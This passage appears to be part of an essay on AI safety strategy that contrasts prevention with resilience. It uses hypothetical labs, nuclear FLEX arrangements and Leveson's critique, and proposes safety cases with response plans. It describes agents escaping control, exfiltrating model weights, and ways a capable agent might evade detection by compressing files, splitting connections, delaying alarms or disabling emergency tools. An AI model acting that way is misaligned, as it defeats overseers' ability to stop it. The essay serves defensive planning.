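| 9 | Three weeks of work done, nine to go | The safeguards are ready |
| 10 | Managers must postpone the launch or go ahead with the old safeguards | Birch releases the model to vetted customers |
| 18 | The safeguards are ready | General release, if the first customers had no serious problems |

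Birch finishes its safeguards nine weeks before Alder, but its reserve accounts for only four of those weeks. The other five come from starting in week 1 instead of week 6. Alder could have gained those five weeks without extra engineers by applying its threshold to unfinished models. It would then have been three weeks late instead of eight.

Whether the break-in happens depends more on the assumptions. Birch avoids it because the warning comes two weeks before the escape and the fallback machines don't have the flaw. If the agents had escaped before anyone ran the hacking test, both laboratories would have had a break-in, and Birch would have saved only the two days that Alder's engineer spent getting approval. If the fallback machines had shared the flaw, Birch might have done no better than Alder.

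The week 1 result could also have been a false alarm, perhaps because the model had seen the practice network's solution during training. If Birch took two weeks to discover this, it would have wasted 24 weeks of engineers' time and slowed its own research for no benefit. After a few such alarms, its managers might take away the on-call engineer's authority, and Birch would gradually come to operate like Alder.

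Regardless of the timing, an inspector who tested only the barriers before week 1 would have given the laboratories the same score, because their barriers were the same.

### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky would have preferred Birch, though not for its barriers. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasted anticipation (preventing harm) with resilience (learning from harm and recovering). Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires less foresight but more "generalizable resources", such as knowledge, wealth and good communication, which people can apply to problems they didn't expect.

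According to Short's review in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people could predict a change and knew what to do about it. If only one of these was true, he wanted more resilience, because a preventive measure might do more harm than good.

Under Wildavsky's rule, an AI laboratory should anticipate ordinary misuse of its models for hacking, because the trend is fairly clear and filters and identity checks help. It should rely more on resilience for abilities that nobody has thought to test. The danger that models escape their developers' control may be the most serious of all, and it is harder to classify. Many researchers predict it but don't agree on a remedy, so the rule would favor resilience.

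Wildavsky also thought that a system stays safe as a whole only if its parts take risks, and that people should "sample the unknown in small doses". Woods describes a similar practice at companies that run large digital services. They accept small failures even during important periods, then review them without assigning blame. They expect the next failure to be different, but the reviews build general skills, such as recognizing an anomaly and deciding which functions to save.

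Short objects that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who bore them. In the July 2026 break-in, for example, OpenAI was running the tests but Hugging Face suffered the attack. Short also disputes Wildavsky's inference that society gets safer because the benefits of new technology outweigh its dangers. Some of the improvement in public health came from governments searching for hazards, which is anticipation.

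### Leveson's criticism and the reply

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of resilience-based safety thinking. In 2006 she edited a book on resilience engineering with Woods and Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher. Hollnagel later proposed "Safety-II", in which organizations would focus on how work usually goes right and value people's ability to adapt. Leveson (2020) called this "a giant step backward" in *Safety III*, arguing that industries with many accidents had long relied on workers to keep things safe, then blamed them when they couldn't.

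Leveson argues that people learn very little from success. *Safety-III*, a later paper of hers (Leveson, 2026), gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that hospitals used hundreds of times before a design flaw caused a massive overdose. Studying the successful treatments would not have revealed the danger. An evaluator that studied only well-behaved models would have the same problem.

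Her other main argument is that people can adapt only if designers have made it possible. She takes three conditions from the engineer Jens Rasmussen. People must be able to detect that something is wrong, get accurate information in time to use it, and have some way to intervene. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the tsunami flooded vital electrical equipment in the basement. The operators were highly trained, but without electricity they lost their instruments and most of their means of acting. Hospitals install backup generators because staff can't produce electricity themselves during an outage.

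Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design?* (2020) identifies the underlying disagreement. Leveson thinks a system is dangerous if its safety depends on people adapting, because its designers should have controlled the hazards. Resilience engineers think this dependence is inevitable, because complex systems are messy.

Woods's reply to designers rests on what he calls "model surprise", which occurs when an event falls outside the designers' picture of how the system works. Better estimates of how often known dangers occur would not help with such an event, and a barrier on a known path would not stop harm that took a different one.

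This reply is correct, but Leveson doesn't claim that designers can foresee everything. She writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed they could. She also accepts that people need flexibility to handle unexpected events, and that resilience will always have limits, which good design can extend. Her criticism is much stronger against an organization that just trusts its staff to cope than against one like Birch, whose on-call engineer has a monitor to consult and a prepared mode to switch to.

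Other researchers also find less difference between risk analysis and resilience than the rhetoric suggests. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) finds conventional risk analysis and resilience about equally suitable for such threats. *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* (Aven, 2022) notes that the literature on Hollnagel's and Leveson's approaches contains little discussion of risk itself. Without an estimate of risk, an organization has trouble deciding how much to spend on either approach.

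### Where extra effort helps most

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) accepts that prevention still matters most for existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. But laboratories' policies already concentrate on prevention, and hardly anyone has planned how laboratories, cloud companies and governments would respond together if it failed. He argues that extra effort may therefore achieve the most in planning that joint response.

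Mengesha gives no figures, but a made-up example shows how both of his claims could be true. Suppose a laboratory has a 10% chance each year of a dangerous failure and would contain 1 in 10 of them, leaving a 9% chance of serious harm. For the same money, it could either reduce the chance of failure to 8% or learn to contain 4 failures in 10. Its existing barriers may be doing most of the work, but the better response is now the better purchase:

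| Annual chance of serious harm | Every failure leaves time to respond | Half of failures leave no time |
|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | 9% | 9.5% |
| Better prevention | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| Better response | 6% | 8% |

If half of the failures leave no time to respond, prevention becomes the better choice. With these numbers, the two options are equally good when three in eight failures leave no time. The disagreement is therefore partly about how quickly AI disasters would unfold, which nobody knows.

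Mengesha also thinks that laboratories spend too little on response, because much of the benefit goes to others. They may also fail to cooperate on prevention, because they don't know exactly where the dangerous level of capability lies. In experiments he cites, players had to pool money to avoid a catastrophe, and their cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much would be enough. Laboratories might still be able to tell one another what they would do if a danger appeared, even if they can't agree on how likely it is.

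### Harm that nobody can undo

Learning from a disaster is useless if the harm is permanent. If a model helped someone release a deadly engineered virus, an excellent review of the laboratory's mistakes would not bring anyone back. Wildavsky and Weiner acknowledged this objection in an early essay, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978). They wrote that when the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover".

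The objection defeats any plan to wait for a catastrophe and adapt afterwards. It is weaker against a response that begins at the first sign of trouble, because many disasters take several steps and only the last may be irreversible. Such a response can work if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose an agent tries to copy a model's weights to a computer outside the laboratory. The file is 2,000 gigabytes and the connection carries 1 gigabyte a second, so copying takes about 33 minutes. If staff need 10 minutes to notice, 30 to decide and 20 to cut the connection, they finish about 27 minutes too late. If the laboratory limits outgoing traffic to a tenth of that speed, copying takes more than five and a half hours, and the same staff can stop it after one hour.

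Neither the speed limit nor the staff would prevent the theft alone. A laboratory can therefore design some of its barriers to give people more time to respond, and judge them by how much time they add. It also has to repeat the calculation for each new model, because a more capable agent may compress the file, split it among several connections or delay the alarm.

Some actions leave no such interval. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can copy them, and once a model has explained how to make a weapon, nobody can make the user forget. A laboratory has to rely on prevention for these actions, and should not treat confidence in its emergency team as a reason to go ahead. A good emergency response could also make managers careless. If they approve riskier tests because they believe the laboratory can always stop them, it may end up no safer than before.

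### Nuclear plants after Fukushima

American nuclear plants have combined the two approaches since the Fukushima accident. Engineers design a plant to withstand a defined set of accidents, called its design basis, using fixed barriers such as thick walls and permanently installed emergency generators. The Fukushima tsunami showed that one event could disable many of these barriers at once.

A task force set up by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended that nuclear plants prepare for a loss of power caused by events they weren't designed to withstand. The NRC then ordered them to do so (NRC, *National SAFER Response Centers*). The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned the requirements of its orders into a general rule.

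The industry calls its solution FLEX. Operators first use the plant's installed equipment, then portable pumps and generators stored on site with reasonable protection from storms and earthquakes. The portable equipment must last until outside help arrives. Depots in Memphis and Phoenix can send more equipment to any American reactor within 24 hours, according to an NRC explainer.

A portable pump can cool a reactor whether a flood, an earthquake or something unexpected has disabled the installed one. Operators need to know which functions to preserve, but they can prepare without predicting the cause of a failure. Such pumps are close to what Wildavsky meant by generalizable resources, although the operators also anticipated a lot, for example by agreeing on standard hoses and couplings.

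Sharing the depots keeps the cost per reactor low. GlobeNewswire's *Nuclear Industry Opens Memphis Response Center to Enhance Plant Safety* (2014) put the cost of each depot at about $40 million to start and $4 million a year to run. Split equally among the 100 reactors then operating, the two depots would cost about $800,000 per reactor to start and $80,000 a year to run. The plants also pay for the equipment they keep on site.

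### How well the nuclear system works

Most of the evidence comes from exercises and inspections. NRC staff watched two trial deliveries, one by road from Memphis to Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and one by air from Phoenix to the Surry plant in Virginia. Both arrived within the required time. These trials show that the depots can move equipment across the country, but after a disaster large enough to need the depots, roads and airports may be in much worse condition than they were during the trials.

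A real storm tested part of the system on 10 August 2020, when extreme winds hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. *Duane Arnold Derecho* (Leech, 2022) reports that the plant lost outside power for 23 hours. It shut down safely, and its installed emergency generators supplied electricity throughout. The storm damaged a building that held FLEX equipment, but the equipment still worked.

The plant was in more danger than this outcome suggests. NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) estimated that an event like this had a 1 in 1,250 chance of damaging the reactor core. The fixed barriers protected the reactor, so the storm showed that the portable equipment could survive high winds but not whether it could have saved the reactor.

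Engineers have also collected reliability data on 589 pieces of FLEX equipment. According to NRC slides, the analysis did not address common-cause failure or how often equipment is unavailable. These are serious gaps for backup equipment. Inspections had already found problems with how plants set up and maintained their arrangements (NRC, 2020).

Outside inspectors must examine at least one sample of FLEX equipment at each plant every year. Under NRC's *Inspection of the Implementation of Mitigation Strategies Order*, they also review the depot program every three years, alternating between the two depots, so they visit each one only about once every six years.

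*Nuclear Safety inFLEXibility*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, points to another weakness. A flood inside a plant could stop workers from reaching the places where they connect the portable equipment, or submerge the machines it is supposed to power. The plant would then have a working generator but no way to use it, which is Leveson's point about intervention.

The depots can also run out of equipment. Each holds five sets and keeps four ready to move. But an NRC commissioner warned that after one emergency, the system might have as little as half its usual equipment for up to three years. During that time, it would be much less able to help if several plants had emergencies at once.

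When nothing goes wrong, the reserve looks idle, which creates pressure to use it for other work. *Utilizing FLEX Equipment for O&M Cost Reduction in Nuclear Power Plants* explores ways to use this emergency equipment in normal operation to cut costs without affecting safety. Regular use might reveal faults sooner, but a generator doing routine work may be worn out or in the wrong place when an emergency begins.

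An AI laboratory could copy the division between fixed barriers and general-purpose help. Its equivalents of the portable pump would be tools to cut network connections, stop every copy of a model, preserve the logs and switch users to an older model. These would work against many kinds of danger. But 24 hours is far too long to wait for help with an escaped agent, so the laboratory would need to keep these tools on site. An outside depot would suit slower work, such as testing a new ability or helping other companies repair flaws. Unlike a reactor, a capable agent might also try to disable the emergency tools.

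### A safety case that covers its own failure

The same division could be built into an AI safety case. An ordinary safety case can already state operating limits and argue that the model is acceptably safe within them. In a combined one, the developer would also have to argue, as a second main claim, that if the model goes outside those limits, staff can regain control before irreversible harm occurs.

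For a hypothetical coding model, the second half might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Limits | Novices using the model can't break into a defended network, and no agent runs unattended for more than eight hours |
| Signs that a limit has failed | A novice succeeds, an agent contacts an unapproved address, or staff can't explain a model's behavior within 30 minutes |
| Response | The on-call engineer blocks the model's outside connections and moves customers to an older model |
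| Time available | Five hours, based on the fastest route to irreversible harm that testers have found |
| Evidence | In the latest unannounced drill, staff stopped every copy in two hours |
| What the response can't cover | Weapon instructions that a user has already received |
| Owner | A named executive, who reviews the remaining risk every month |

Leveson's three conditions are the main tests of this claim. Staff must be able to detect the problem from the signs, get the information within the time available, and carry out the response. The sign about unexplained behavior is included because the others cover only anticipated dangers.

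The role of risk owner comes from established safety engineering. Feakins and colleagues explain that some risk always remains after engineers have done what they can, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. In a combined safety case, the owner would also have to accept the dangers that the response can't cover. For those dangers, the developer should provide stronger evidence about its barriers, since it can't rely on the response if they fail.

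The limits on the model should depend on how well the laboratory's response performs. If the next drill took seven hours, the laboratory would no longer meet its five-hour deadline. It could slow outgoing traffic to gain time, run fewer copies of the model so that staff could stop them sooner, or withdraw some of the model's tools. A more capable model would probably shorten the time available. The laboratory would then have to tighten the limits until it could respond in time, even if every barrier still passed its tests.

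Drills provide weaker evidence than the table might suggest. A laboratory that succeeds in all ten of its independent, unannounced drills can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 26%. After 30 successes in 30 drills, that upper bound is still about 10%. Real surprises will also differ from the drills. A developer therefore shouldn't multiply a tiny barrier failure rate by a tiny response failure rate and present the result as the risk.

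Someone also has to check whether different organizations' responses are compatible. Two laboratories might both be counting on the same evaluator, or a laboratory might expect its cloud provider to cut off a model that the provider has no procedure for stopping. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which laboratories, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for the same set of scenarios. Each plan would give the trigger, the action and the resources committed. The registry could reveal such conflicts before an emergency. Sensitive details could be restricted to the organizations that need them.

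Mengesha warns that organizations might file impressive plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out. Requiring drill results with each plan would make this harder. He also suggests that companies put up money they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers, though a company might then choose triggers it never expected to reach.

A regulator would also have to avoid rewarding laboratories for rarely using their fallback mode. Leveson cites industries in which authorities rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. Staff hid minor incidents, nobody investigated the causes, and serious accidents increased. A laboratory that often used its fallback mode might have unsafe models, or it might be noticing problems that others missed. The regulator should therefore judge it by how early it acted and what it learned, and not treat a year without using the fallback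 mode as proof of safety.
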